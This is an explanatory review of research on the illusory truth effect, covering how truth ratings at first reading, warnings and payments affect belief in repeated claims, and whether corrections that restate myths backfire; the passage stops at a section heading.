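# Countering the illusory truth effect: accuracy prompts and the repetition of myths in corrections

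## How repetition makes a claim seem true

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a claim as truer when they have seen or heard it before. It occurs with both true and false claims. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychologists have since found it with trivia, rumours, news headlines, opinions and marketing claims, and in people aged from 5 to 80. Repetition does not reliably make headlines phrased as questions or wildly implausible claims seem truer.

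Countering the effect raises two practical questions. Does judging a claim's truth on first reading protect people from the effect later? And does a correction that restates a myth ("vaccines do not cause autism") strengthen the myth by repeating it? The answers depend a good deal on why repetition makes claims seem true.

### The standard experiment

The usual experiment has an exposure phase and a test phase. In the exposure phase, participants read a series of claims, typically half true and half false, which the researchers have picked so that few people will know which is which. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) used only trivia claims that earlier raters had called true between 35% and 65% of the time. One false claim was "The mouth of a sea urchin is on its top" (it is on the bottom). Some researchers just have participants read the claims,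 while others give them a task, such as rating how interesting each claim is.

The test phase comes after a delay of a few minutes to several weeks. Participants see the old claims mixed with new ones and rate the truth of each, often on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Careful researchers also swap the sets, so that the claims half the participants have seen before are new to the other half. This prevents a difference in believability between the sets from being mistaken for an effect of repetition.

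In an invented example, one participant rates four repeated claims 5, 4, 4 and 3, a mean of 4.0, and four new claims 4, 4, 3 and 3, a mean of 3.5. The illusory truth effect for this participant is 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 points. This is a half-point shift towards "true", not a change from disbelief to belief.

Some researchers instead compare how people rate the same claim at first and second reading. But people must then rate the claim's truth during the exposure phase, which may itself shrink the effect, so the difference between repeated and new claims is a more useful measure here.

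To compare experiments that use different rating scales, researchers divide the difference in ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If the standard deviation in the invented example were one point, the effect size, written d, would be 0.5. That is close to the result of Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies, which *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) cites as d = 0.49. Ye and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report inflated effects, and their newer estimate is g = 0.37 (g is nearly the same measure as d).

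It is hard to say how well either number applies to ordinary life. Most experimenters tell participants at the start that some of the claims are false, but advertisers and politicians give no such warning. Jalbert and colleagues tested the warning in three experiments and found the effect more than twice as large without it. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between warned and unwarned participants across the whole literature, but the experiments they compared differ in many other ways, so random assignment within one experiment is the better test. The average may therefore be too low for trivia that people see without a warning. But news headlines, which are closer to the claims people worry about, produce a smaller effect than trivia does.

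### Fluency and familiarity

Most psychologists attribute the effect to processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads and understands a statement. Someone reading for the first time that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top has to picture the animal and work out where the mouth is. The sentence is easier to understand the second time. The reader notices this ease but doesn't realize it comes from the earlier reading, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true.

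If repeated claims seem truer because they are easier to process, anything that makes a statement easier to read should also make it seem truer, even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz tested this by showing people statements in black or yellow on a white background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, participants judged the easy-to-read black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were, and judged the hard-to-read yellow ones true at chance level.

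Fluency is often a decent guide to truth, so relying on it isn't stupid. Jalbert and colleagues note that when people assess a claim, they consider whether it fits what they already believe, is coherent, comes from a credible source, is believed by others and is supported by evidence. A claim that passes these checks also tends to be easier to process. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, add that fluency and truth frequently go together in the real world, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. When researchers taught participants to associate fluency with falsehood instead, the effect of repetition reversed.

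The rule of thumb fails because people are better at noticing that a statement is easy to process than at working out why. The ease feels much the same whether the statement fits what a person already knows or a company has advertised it on buses for a month.

Familiarity is closely related to fluency. It is the quick, automatic sense of having encountered something before, without remembering where or whether it was true. Recollection is the slower, effortful memory of those details. Familiarity is also often informative, since people tend to hear widely accepted claims often. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, describe the inference as "I have heard that before, so there must be something to it!" But one persistent source can make a claim as familiar as a hundred independent sources can. A few repetitions are enough to have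 an effect. Hassan and Barber found that people rated a claim as truer the more often they had encountered it, with the largest gains at the second encounter.

Fluency may not fully explain the effect. Repetition often changes truth ratings more than print quality does, which suggests that it does something besides making words easy to read. Unkelbach, Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Truth by Repetition*, favour the referential account. On this account, a statement's parts ("sea urchin", "mouth", "top") call up related ideas in memory, and repetition links those ideas into a coherent network that makes the statement seem true. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, found support for this account when people gave higher truth ratings to statements they had never read but might infer, even wrongly, from ones they had. The two accounts are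 compatible, and a stronger network could be one reason a repeated statement feels fluent.

*Illusory implications* also offers an explanation that goes back to Gilbert, in which people believe any idea when they first encounter it and only afterwards "unbelieve" it. This does not easily explain the coloured-ink result, since Reber and Schwarz's participants had seen all the statements equally often.

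### Knowing the right answer

Reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean can make the claim seem truer even to someone who knows that the Pacific is. Researchers long assumed that repetition only sways people who don't know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* by mixing claims that participants were likely to know about with claims that they were not. Repetition raised truth ratings for both kinds, even for falsehoods that contradicted facts the participants had in memory.

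Participants rated repeated falsehoods as truer than comparable new ones, but both ratings could be at the low end of the scale, so they did not necessarily come to believe the claim about the Atlantic. The result is still uncomfortable because it suggests that people can know the right answer and fail to use it.

Fazio and colleagues went further and asked which comes first in a judgement, knowledge or fluency. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the right answer, F the probability that fluency leads the person to say "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. For a false claim, the chance of a "true" answer is then:

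- if people consult knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- if fluency comes first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Repetition increases F. When everyone can retrieve the right answer, K = 1. The first formula then gives zero whatever F is, so repetition should have no effect, whereas the second gives F, so repetition should have its full effect. Fazio and colleagues found that the second, fluency-first formula fitted their data better.

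That part of the 2015 work now looks doubtful. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, pointed out that a falsehood could count as "known" in the original study if only 60% of an earlier group had got it right, so many participants may not have known it. They also argued that confirming a truth is easier than catching a falsehood, because a false sentence is a poorer prompt for the relevant memory and the reader must still notice the conflict. When they allowed for this and reanalysed seven existing data sets, neither version was clearly better supported.

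In the first new experiment, 198 people judged true claims, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods so implausible that almost anyone would reject them. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on the true claims, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the implausible ones. The knowledge-first formula fitted these answers well and the fluency-first formula did not. In the second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each claim, either a helpful one ("Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not") or an irrelevant one. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not shrink the repetition effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge simply stops people from relying on fluency.

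Fazio and colleagues' basic finding still holds, since repetition made even the most implausible falsehoods seem slightly more true. But the explanation has changed. Strong knowledge does seem to weaken the effect, and people may well consult it before they rely on fluency. The practical difficulty is then getting them to recall what they know at the right moment.

### Corrections that fall short and corrections that backfire

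In the studies described so far, nobody told the participants which claims were false. Even after a credible correction, people often still rely on false information in their reasoning. This is called the continued influence effect.

Researchers usually study the continued influence of withdrawn information with a story told in 10 to 15 short messages. In Johnson and Seifert's well-known version, a warehouse burns down. An early message points to careless storage as the cause, and a later message withdraws it. Participants then answer questions about the fire, and they still rely on the withdrawn information. This happens even among people who demonstrably remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. Researchers can turn such answers into an inference score, which measures belief indirectly through questions that depend on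 the claim without stating it. This is useful because asking "Do you believe X?" exposes the person to X.

Ecker and colleagues describe one way a false claim could still seem true after it has been corrected. A question brings the claim to mind automatically because it is familiar, but remembering the correction takes recollection, which sometimes fails. Recollection also fades over time while familiarity stays fairly steady, so a correction may lose some of its effect over the following weeks.

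A correction usually has to mention the myth it corrects, which makes the myth more familiar. There would be a familiarity backfire effect if that added familiarity left people believing the myth more than they did before the correction, or more than people who never encountered the myth.

Backfire is easy to confuse with continued influence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group rates its belief in a myth at 6 out of 10. Straight after a correction the rating is 2, and three weeks later it has risen to 4. The correction only partly worked, and some of its benefit wore off. It would have backfired only if the rating had risen above 6, where it was before the correction.

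The comparison with people who never met the claim is harder to interpret. If they rate the myth at 3, and people who read the myth and then a correction rate it at 4, the extra point may be left over from the myth itself, an effect called continued influence. To attribute the increase to the correction, researchers need to test a standalone correction on people who haven't met the false claim before. If those people then rate the myth above 3, the correction has increased their belief in it.

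*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* shows that corrections normally succeed only in part. That is no reason to stop making them. Lowering belief from 6 to 4 is still worthwhile, though a correction that raised it from 6 to 7 would be worse than saying nothing.

There are two points at which to intervene. The first is when people initially read a claim, before repetition has made it feel easy. They can be asked then to judge whether it is true, as Brashier and colleagues did. The second is when the claim is corrected, though readers may already remember it by then, or may first learn it from the correction.

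## Judging whether a claim is true when it is first read

Repeating a claim usually increases belief in it less if people judged whether it was true when they first read it. Ye and colleagues estimate the illusory truth effect at g = 0.47 in studies where participants only read or heard the claims at first, and at 0.42 where they did a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each claim was. Where participants rated the claims' truth, the estimate is 0.10, and the data are compatible with no effect.

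Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis, which Jalbert and colleagues cite, found a much smaller gap (d = 0.45 when people first rated the claims' truth and 0.62 when they did another task or none). The newer estimate is probably more reliable because it draws on far more studies. As with warnings, experiments that randomly assign people's first task are a better test than these averages, and they also give some idea of why a truth rating would help.

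### Known and unknown falsehoods

Brashier and colleagues suspected that people believe repeated falsehoods, even when they know enough to reject them, because nothing prompts them to use that knowledge. They ran four experiments, the first with 103 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the others with 99, 68 and 89 students at Duke University. In the exposure phase, half the participants rated how interesting each claim was and the other half rated how true it was. The test phase was the usual one, but the researchers analysed only the false claims.

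The falsehoods in the first experiment contradicted fairly well-known facts (e.g. "The fastest land animal is the leopard"). People who had first rated how interesting statements were later gave repeated falsehoods a mean truth rating of 2.85 out of 6 and new ones 2.69, which is the usual illusory truth effect. People who had first rated how true statements were gave repeated falsehoods a mean of 2.69 and new ones 2.74, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

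That result may simply reflect extra thinking time, since truth raters spent 5.6 seconds on each claim and interest raters only 4.1. Truth raters may also have become more sceptical of everything. To test these explanations, the researchers added falsehoods to the later experiments that hardly anyone could catch, such as "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield" (it was Arthur). If extra time or general scepticism explained the result, rating truth should help with these falsehoods too.

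The third experiment was a better test than the second because the researchers checked what each participant knew. After the final ratings, participants answered a multiple-choice question about each falsehood, choosing between the right answer, the wrong answer from the claim, and "don't know". They answered 44% of the questions correctly, and the researchers treated a correct answer as showing that the participant knew the fact. The fourth experiment was the same except for a two-day delay between the exposure and test phases.

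| Experiment | Falsehoods | First rating | Repeated | New | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no delay) | Known | Interest | 2.95 | 2.66 | +0.29 |
| 3 (no delay) | Known | Truth | 2.32 | 2.44 | −0.12 |
| 3 (no delay) | Unknown | Interest | 4.07 | 3.93 | +0.14 |
| 3 (no delay) | Unknown | Truth | 4.02 | 3.87 | +0.15 |
| 4 (two days) | Known | Interest | 2.87 | 2.67 | +0.20 |
| 4 (two days) | Known | Truth | 2.52 | 2.61 | −0.09 |
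| 4 (two days) | Unknown | Interest | 4.10 | 3.96 | +0.14 |
| 4 (two days) | Unknown | Truth | 4.08 | 3.91 | +0.17 |

With no delay, rating claims for truth when first reading them reduced the repetition effect for known falsehoods from +0.29 to −0.12, a drop of 0.41 points. It made almost no difference for unknown falsehoods (+0.14 against +0.15). After two days, the drop was 0.29 points for known falsehoods, and there was none for unknown ones. Neither of the two negative effects differs reliably from zero, so they are not evidence that repetition made known falsehoods less believable.

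To conclude that truth ratings help only when people know the facts, researchers must show that the ratings reduce the effect reliably more for known falsehoods than for unknown ones. It isn't enough that the effect disappears for the known ones and remains for the unknown ones. The test is a three-way interaction between first rating, knowledge and repetition, which was significant in the third experiment (p = .006) and the fourth (p = .033), but not in the second (p = .133).

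In that second experiment, truth ratings seemed to help a little even with unknown falsehoods. Repetition raised the share that people called true by 12 percentage points when they had first rated the claims for interest, and by 5 when they had first rated them for truth. Brashier and colleagues suggest that the interaction fell short of significance because they had estimated knowledge from an earlier group's answers rather than the participants' own. That is plausible, but the claim about knowledge still rests on 157 people at one university.

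### Why a truth rating might help

Brashier and colleagues favour the knowledge account, which holds that rating a claim for truth makes people search their memory. Someone who reads that the leopard is the fastest land animal remembers that it is the cheetah, and is then more likely to notice the mistake next time. If this account is the full explanation, rating claims for truth should not help when people know nothing about the subject.

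Another possibility is that people store a "true" or "false" tag with the claim and later rely on the tag instead of on how easily the claim reads. Tagging a claim doesn't require knowing facts about the topic, so it could help with any claim. But the tag should stop working once people forget it. Anything that lowered the first truth rating should also lower the later one.

Or people may remember the answer they gave and repeat it to be consistent. The ratings would then be weak evidence of what people believe.

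Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, made such copying harder by changing the scale. Their American participants first rated news headlines for interest or truth on a six-point scale, and later rated accuracy on a four-point scale. In the first experiment, with 172 people, repetition had an effect of d = 0.33 after interest ratings and 0.10 after truth ratings, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .085). The sample was probably too small, so they ran a second experiment with 403 people. The effects were 0.38 and 0.13, and the difference was clear.

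So people were not just repeating the same number, although someone who remembers answering "false" can still pick a low number on a new scale. In the second experiment, the small effect that remained after truth ratings was close to significant (p = .059), so "reduced" is a safer word than "eliminated".

In the second experiment, having people rate headlines for truth when they first read them reduced the effect of repetition more for false headlines (from 0.21 points to 0.01) than for true ones (from 0.15 to 0.07). This is also somewhat reassuring, because a method that made people doubt everything they had read before would be of limited use. However, Calvillo and Smelter had not predicted the difference, and it was barely significant.

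The effects of tagging claims and copying earlier answers should both fade with time, and there is some evidence that they do. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no illusory truth effect when people rated truth twice, ten minutes apart. The effect appeared when the ratings were a week apart, or when the first task was something other than rating truth.

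Their own explanation is about how people interpret fluency. Readers who can tell that a claim feels easy to process because they have just read it needn't take that ease as a sign of truth. The repetition may be unusually obvious when they rate the same claim in the same way ten minutes later, and less obvious after a week. This explanation fits the findings about as well as forgotten tags do.

The Duke participants were still protected against known falsehoods at two days, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the protection wears off after roughly two days is too pessimistic for those claims. It is unclear how much longer the protection would have lasted.

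### Whether knowledge is required

The knowledge account does not fully explain why rating truth at first reading helps, because it also helps with claims about products that don't exist. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) used product claims for invented brands such as Yabu and Pulki. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 claims, did arithmetic for about a minute, and then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer. In a second experiment, 519 other people rated truth from the start, and there was no reliable difference between repeated and new claims, even though the sample was large enough to detect a small one.

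The researchers did not randomly assign people to reading or rating, since these were separate experiments. But they recruited both groups from the same online panel and used the same materials, so it is hard to see what other than the rating would have removed the effect.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether truth raters learn that claims from the exposure phase are unreliable and stop trusting familiar claims in general. In earlier experiments, half the claims in that phase had been false, so familiarity did not indicate whether a claim was true. The researchers labelled most of the claims as advertising for some participants and as scientific findings for others. If people were adjusting to the quality of what they had read, repetition should have raised belief in the mostly scientific group and lowered it in the mostly advertising group. Repetition had no reliable effect on belief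 in either group.

They think the tag account fits better. People who rated truth from the start gave advertising claims lower ratings both at first reading and later, after the labels were removed, as if they remembered some of their doubts. People who had only read the claims showed no significant difference. But the two results are nearly the same (p = .033 and p = .052, both with tiny effects), so this is weak evidence for the tag account. The stronger finding is that the illusory truth effect disappeared for claims nobody could have checked against memory.

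Nadarevic and Erdfelder also used ambiguous claims, which most people know little about, and they too found no illusory truth effect after ten minutes. So people probably don't need relevant knowledge to be protected for a few minutes. Knowledge may make the protection last, because people forget a brief judgement about an unfamiliar claim sooner than they forget a fact they already know, such as that cheetahs are fast.

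This does not explain why truth ratings had no effect on unknown falsehoods in the third Duke experiment, even without a delay. One possible reason is that participants judged 100 claims in the exposure phase, compared with 60 in the advertising study and 16 headlines in Calvillo and Smelter's, and may not have remembered many of their judgements. Another is that their judgements were often wrong. They rated new unknown falsehoods about 3.9 out of 6 on average, slightly on the "true" side, so any tag they stored would often have been "true". Both reasons are guesses. A direct test would compare known and unknown falsehoods after ten minutes and again after a week.

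Brashier told Nieman Lab that focusing on accuracy may not work for repeated misinformation in the news, because people vary so much in what they know about politics. However, the headlines in Calvillo and Smelter's second experiment were all political, and rating their truth still helped. Participants were tested in the same session, so Brashier could still be right about what happens weeks later.

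### Professional content moderators

Content moderators, who review posts for technology companies and decide which to remove, read the same false claims again and again. Some former moderators told The Verge that the material had gradually made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust. But people whose job is to evaluate content might habitually ask whether it is true, which could protect them.

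Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, studied the effect with TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators, mostly from India and the Philippines. First, 199 moderators rated 16 headlines about COVID-19 for interest, filled in some questionnaires, and then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as accurate, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The researchers describe this as a 7.1% increase, which is the relative change; the absolute difference is only about three percentage points. The moderators were still susceptible to the effect despite their training.

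Before trying the remedy on moderators, the researchers tested it on 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Among people who had first rated the headlines for interest, repetition raised ratings of false headlines by 0.11 points on a six-point scale in India and 0.12 in the Philippines. Among those who had first rated them for accuracy, repetition lowered the ratings by 0.03 and 0.05 points. Only the Philippine decrease differed reliably from zero, so the safest reading is that the effect disappeared rather than reversed. These samples are the largest in this line of research and extend it beyond American students.

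The last experiment, with 239 other moderators, had a similar result. Repetition raised ratings of false headlines by 0.09 points when moderators had first rated the headlines for interest, and rating them for accuracy instead reduced that effect by 0.15. The estimate of this reduction is much less certain than those from the public, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the researchers could not tell which group they had belonged to. Because the moderators gave all their ratings in a single session, the experiment doesn't show what would happen over months of moderating.

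### Warnings and payments

A general warning that some claims are false takes less effort than rating every claim, and it can work if it comes early enough. In Jalbert and colleagues' first experiment, 220 students read trivia claims and judged them three to six days later. Students who had read no warning put 70% of repeated claims on the "true" side of the scale, compared with 60% for those told beforehand that half the claims were false. Both groups rated 51% of new claims as true, so the warning roughly halved the effect of repetition. In two further experiments, with 282 and 404 people, a warning given only just before the test phase did not reduce the effect.

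However, early warnings reduced belief in repeated true claims as much as in false ones, and people became no better at telling them apart. Jalbert and colleagues suggest that a warning makes readers distrustful, which leads them to think of alternatives. Someone who reads that a triathlon begins with cycling might wonder whether it begins with swimming, and remember that possibility later. With trivia this obscure, a warning can produce little except distrust. With better-known facts, it might also prompt people to use their knowledge, but these experiments did not test that.

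Truth ratings can add protection beyond a warning. Brashier and colleagues told all their participants that some claims were false, but those who rated how interesting the claims were still showed the illusory truth effect. Truth ratings and warnings also overlap, because asking whether a claim is true implies that it may be false. Ye and colleagues think this overlap may explain why they found no benefit from warnings across the literature.

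Paying people for correct answers has been less successful. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) had 321 people read claims and then judge which were true. Some could earn up to €12, gaining 10 cents for each correct answer and losing 10 for each mistake. Others could earn up to €6, or nothing extra. Participants called 63% of repeated claims and 51% of new ones true, and the money made no reliable difference to that gap. Those offered the largest bonus may have tried harder, as they spent 4.2 seconds on each answer, compared with 3.8 for those offered no bonus.

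But participants in all three groups were right only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They had little knowledge that payment could encourage them to use, so the result doesn't rule out that payment would help with better-known facts.

Brashier and Rand also tested a small reward, according to Nieman Lab. About 600 people rated how interesting some trivia claims were, then judged whether those and other claims were true. Half could win a $1 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was correct. The bonus did not help, nor did it help about 590 other people when the researchers mentioned it with every question.

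In both studies, people earned money for accurate answers in the test phase, after they had read the claims once. Like the late warnings, the money may have come too late. Neither study tested whether paying people to judge accurately at first reading would work better.

### Accuracy nudges

Accuracy focus is easily confused with an accuracy nudge, a reminder to think about accuracy that is meant to improve what people share. The moderator study has "accuracy prompts" in its title, but its participants rated every headline and the outcome was later belief, so the prompts count as accuracy focus here.

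According to Calvillo and Smelter, nudges are based on the idea that people often spread false news without meaning to, because something other than truth guides their choice. Someone might share a headline because it is funny, but hold back if reminded to consider whether it is true. The reminder would be useful even if the person's belief in the headline never changed. Because sharing can fall without a change in belief, a fall in sharing is not evidence that a nudge weakens the illusory truth effect.

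Lin and colleagues cite field experiments, and survey experiments in several countries, in which nudges reduced the sharing of misinformation, but they do not say by how much. They recommend occasionally asking moderators to judge the accuracy of what they are reviewing, even when they are mainly checking for something else. This would be less work than the method Lin and colleagues tested, in which people rated every headline in the exposure phase, but it may protect moderators less. An occasional question might put moderators in the habit of checking everything they read, or it might help only with the posts it asks about.

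## Whether a correction that restates a myth strengthens it

Asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first read it does not help once the claim has spread. A correction is then needed, and it usually has to repeat the claim.

### How familiarity and recollection compete

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, give the example of telling parents that playing Mozart to a child will not raise its IQ. A parent told this becomes more familiar with the supposed link between Mozart and IQ, but also remembers that it is false. Because that memory fades sooner than the familiarity, belief in the myth can gradually rise again over the following weeks.

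When a parent reads that a claim is true, familiarity and recollection both favour believing it, so forgetting the confirmation has little effect. Belief in corrected myths should therefore drift back toward its earlier level as people forget the correction, while belief in affirmed facts holds steady. The drift should be larger in older people, because recollection declines with age much more than familiarity does.

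For a correction to backfire instead of merely wearing off, the added familiarity would have to outweigh whatever the reader still recollects.

### The flu-vaccine flyer and the older adults

Much of the worry that corrections can backfire comes from an unpublished experiment by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which Schwarz and colleagues (2007) describe in a review. Some participants read a flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that set myths about flu vaccination ("The side effects are worse than the flu") against facts. Others read a version with only the facts, or no flyer.

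Right after reading the myths-and-facts flyer, people called 4% of the myths true and 3% of the facts false. Half an hour later, they called 15% of the myths true and 2% of the facts false. They also had less favourable attitudes to the vaccine, and weaker intentions to get it, than people who had read no flyer. The facts-only flyer still had its intended effect.

The rise from 4% to 15% in the share of myths called true shows only forgetting. Swire and colleagues point out that no figures are available for how many of the myths people without a flyer believed. If they would have called a hypothetical 30% true, the flyer was still helping.

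The result for attitudes does meet the definition of backfire, since it has a comparison group. But familiarity may not be the cause. People who distrust vaccines may harden their views when challenged, which psychologists call a worldview backfire effect. Cameron and colleagues later tested the same flyer and measured knowledge beforehand and a week afterwards. According to Ecker and colleagues, the flyer reduced misconceptions.

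*How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005) is a related published study of 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. Participants saw health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times. Either thirty minutes or three days later, participants said whether each claim was true, false or new.

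After thirty minutes, the older adults judged 28% of the claims labeled "false" to be true if they had seen them once and 17% if they had seen them three times, so repeating the warning helped. After three days, repeating it increased these errors, which Schwarz and colleagues report as 29% for one warning and 40% for three.

This reversal is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's theory that people believe an idea first and "unbelieve" it afterwards. If the errors came from failing to tag a claim as false, three warnings should work better than one at any delay. The older adults did better with three warnings after half an hour, so they had evidently stored the warnings but later forgot them.

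The study is much weaker as evidence of backfire. Swire and colleagues note that it had no uncorrected group and no ratings from before the corrections, so nobody knows how many of the claims the older adults would have believed anyway. It could easily have been more than 40%, because the researchers picked claims that were not obviously true or false. They also did not want to give people false health information, so all the claims were actually true, and some participants may therefore have distrusted the labels. The 40% is also probably based on only about 16 people, because the 32 older adults were divided between two delays.

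### Familiar myths over three weeks

Swire and colleagues measured belief before and after the correction. They chose 20 common myths and 20 facts. Participants rated their belief in each from 0 to 10, then immediately read an explanation of whether it was true. Some explanations gave only the verdict, and others added three or four sentences of detail. The brief corrections repeated the myth twice, so participants saw it three times in all.

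The first experiment had 93 students, aged 16 to 28, who rated the claims again immediately, after half an hour or after a week. The second had 109 people aged 50 to 87, some of whom rated them again after three weeks.

Mean belief in the myths began at 6.03 among the students and 5.92 in the older group. It fell after the corrections and had partly recovered a week later, but it stayed below its starting level in both groups, even at three weeks. Belief in the affirmed facts barely changed between half an hour and one week, as the familiarity account predicts. But between the first and third weeks, the older group's belief in the facts fell about as much as their belief in the myths rose. By then they seem to have been forgetting the verdicts on both.

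People aged 65 and over retained the corrections less well than those aged 50 to 64, which also fits the account. Among the students, belief in one myth, that cancer screening is greatly beneficial, had risen from 5.04 to 5.33 a week after a brief correction. A small rise in one myth out of 20 could easily be chance.

The design may have made backfire less likely, because participants rated each claim's truth before they read the correction, and Brashier and colleagues' experiments suggest that such ratings can themselves weaken the effect of repetition. Swire and colleagues argue that people probably judge doubtful claims spontaneously anyway, but Brashier and colleagues' participants who rated claims for interest evidently didn't do so enough to protect themselves from that effect. The myths were also already well known (earlier raters gave them a mean familiarity of 4.46 out of 5), so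 another mention could add little.

### Myths that readers have not met before

A claim gains the most familiarity the first time someone encounters it, so a correction should be most likely to backfire when it introduces the myth to someone who hasn't heard it. Ecker and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people.

The study used six false and six true claims, chosen from 48 candidates because hardly anyone had heard them. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. The corrections came from an invented fact-checking group and only repeated the claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. Most participants took the test a week later, and nobody had to rate the claims' truth beforehand. A bare correction and a long delay should both lead people to rely on familiarity.

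The researchers measured inference scores first and then asked participants to rate their belief in the claims directly. In the first experiment, with 371 people, those who read only the corrections had a mean inference score for the false claims of 5.40 out of 10, compared with 5.06 for those who read nothing. The difference was a small but statistically significant backfire effect (p = .022). The two groups' direct belief ratings were almost identical, at 4.39 and 4.38.

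Familiarity doesn't explain the small rise very well. People who read the claims and then the corrections had seen the myths most often, yet their inference score was only 5.04. They may have remembered the corrections better, but if familiarity were strong enough to cause backfire, their score might still show some sign of it.

The rise did not recur in the second or third experiment. In the second, with 939 people, the scores a week later were 4.99 for those who had read only corrections and 5.01 for those who had read nothing. In the third, with 408 people, the corrections reduced the score from 5.11 to 4.74. Another group in that experiment had to memorise complicated dot patterns while reading the corrections, which should hamper recollection more than familiarity. They scored 5.08, so the corrections neither helped nor harmed them.

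The one-week belief ratings from the second experiment are a useful worked example, because they separate several effects that are easy to confuse:

| What participants had read | Mean belief in false claims (0–10) | Difference from no exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.29 | – |
| Claim only | 5.06 | +0.77 |
| Correction only | 3.99 | −0.30 |
| Claim, then correction | 3.82 | −0.47 |

The +0.77 is an illusory truth effect. A backfire effect would appear as a positive number for people who had read only the correction, but their figure is −0.30, which is not reliably different from zero. For people who had already read the claim, the benefit of the correction is 5.06 − 3.82 = 1.24 points, enough to cancel the increase caused by reading the claim.

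The corrections had worked much better at first. People tested immediately after reading only the corrections gave the false claims a mean rating of 2.37, 1.92 points below the no-exposure group. A week later the gap was 0.30, so about five-sixths of the benefit had disappeared. Belief in true claims was 5.56 immediately after a confirmation and 5.71 a week later. Swire and colleagues found the same difference between myths and facts, but here early truth ratings could not have produced it.

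Ecker and colleagues recruited the no-exposure groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random. In the second experiment, about 16% of the people due to return after a week dropped out. Small differences from the no-exposure group therefore deserve some caution, whether they suggest that a correction backfires or helps. Across the three experiments, excluding people who memorised complicated patterns, the mean inference score was 5.06 for people with no exposure and 5.01 for people who saw only a correction.

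### Denials that raise suspicion

Autry and Duarte (2021), in *Correcting the unknown*, found that corrections of unfamiliar information could backfire. Participants read passages that either mentioned a detail, such as a blue car, or left it out. The passage then denied the detail ("not blue"), replaced it ("red") or did neither. Among participants who had not read about a blue car earlier in the passage, the denial led to more mentions of one in answers to open-ended questions.

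They argued that earlier researchers had missed the effect because their corrections were easy to understand. A reader who sees "Hospitals are busier on full moons" labeled "FALSE" knows which claim the writer is rejecting. An unexpected denial takes more thought, which might make the denied idea more familiar.

The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Prike and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, point out that the significant result came from a single passage and was not significant in a second experiment with more varied material. Some of the denials were also odd. A reader told that a table was "not square", when nobody has mentioned a table, may well wonder why the writer brought it up.

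Prike and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,156 people, using news reports in which someone denied a possible cause of an event. In one report, a football club denied that it had left out its star player because of a failed drug test. In the first experiment, 276 people answered open-ended questions, and the answers of those who read only the denial did not differ reliably from the answers of those who read no cause at all (p = .151).

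The second experiment had 604 people and used rating scales. Denials reduced belief in the false cause when people were tested immediately (d = 0.48). After a week, the denials made no difference (d = 0.04), and the data were about 12 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. However, the researchers had replaced the two reports whose denials they thought readers would trust least, so this result applies to corrections that people have little reason to doubt.

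The third experiment reused those two reports with another 276 people. In one report, a city spokesperson denied that building a sports arena had caused a budget deficit. Denials that invited doubt did increase mentions of the false cause on open-ended questions (p = .020), but they had no reliable effect on rating scales. One participant reasoned that if officials said the arena was not to blame, "it is probably due to the sports arena".

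That participant inferred something from the denial rather than mistaking familiarity for truth. A suspicious denial can be evidence that there is something to deny, so believing the claim more may even be sensible. The open-ended result is also shaky because people who read no denial hardly ever mentioned the false cause, so their score could hardly have been lower. Readers' distrust could still plausibly make a correction backfire, but the remedy would be a more trustworthy source, since leaving out the myth would not remove the distrust.

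### The vaccine experiment that did not replicate

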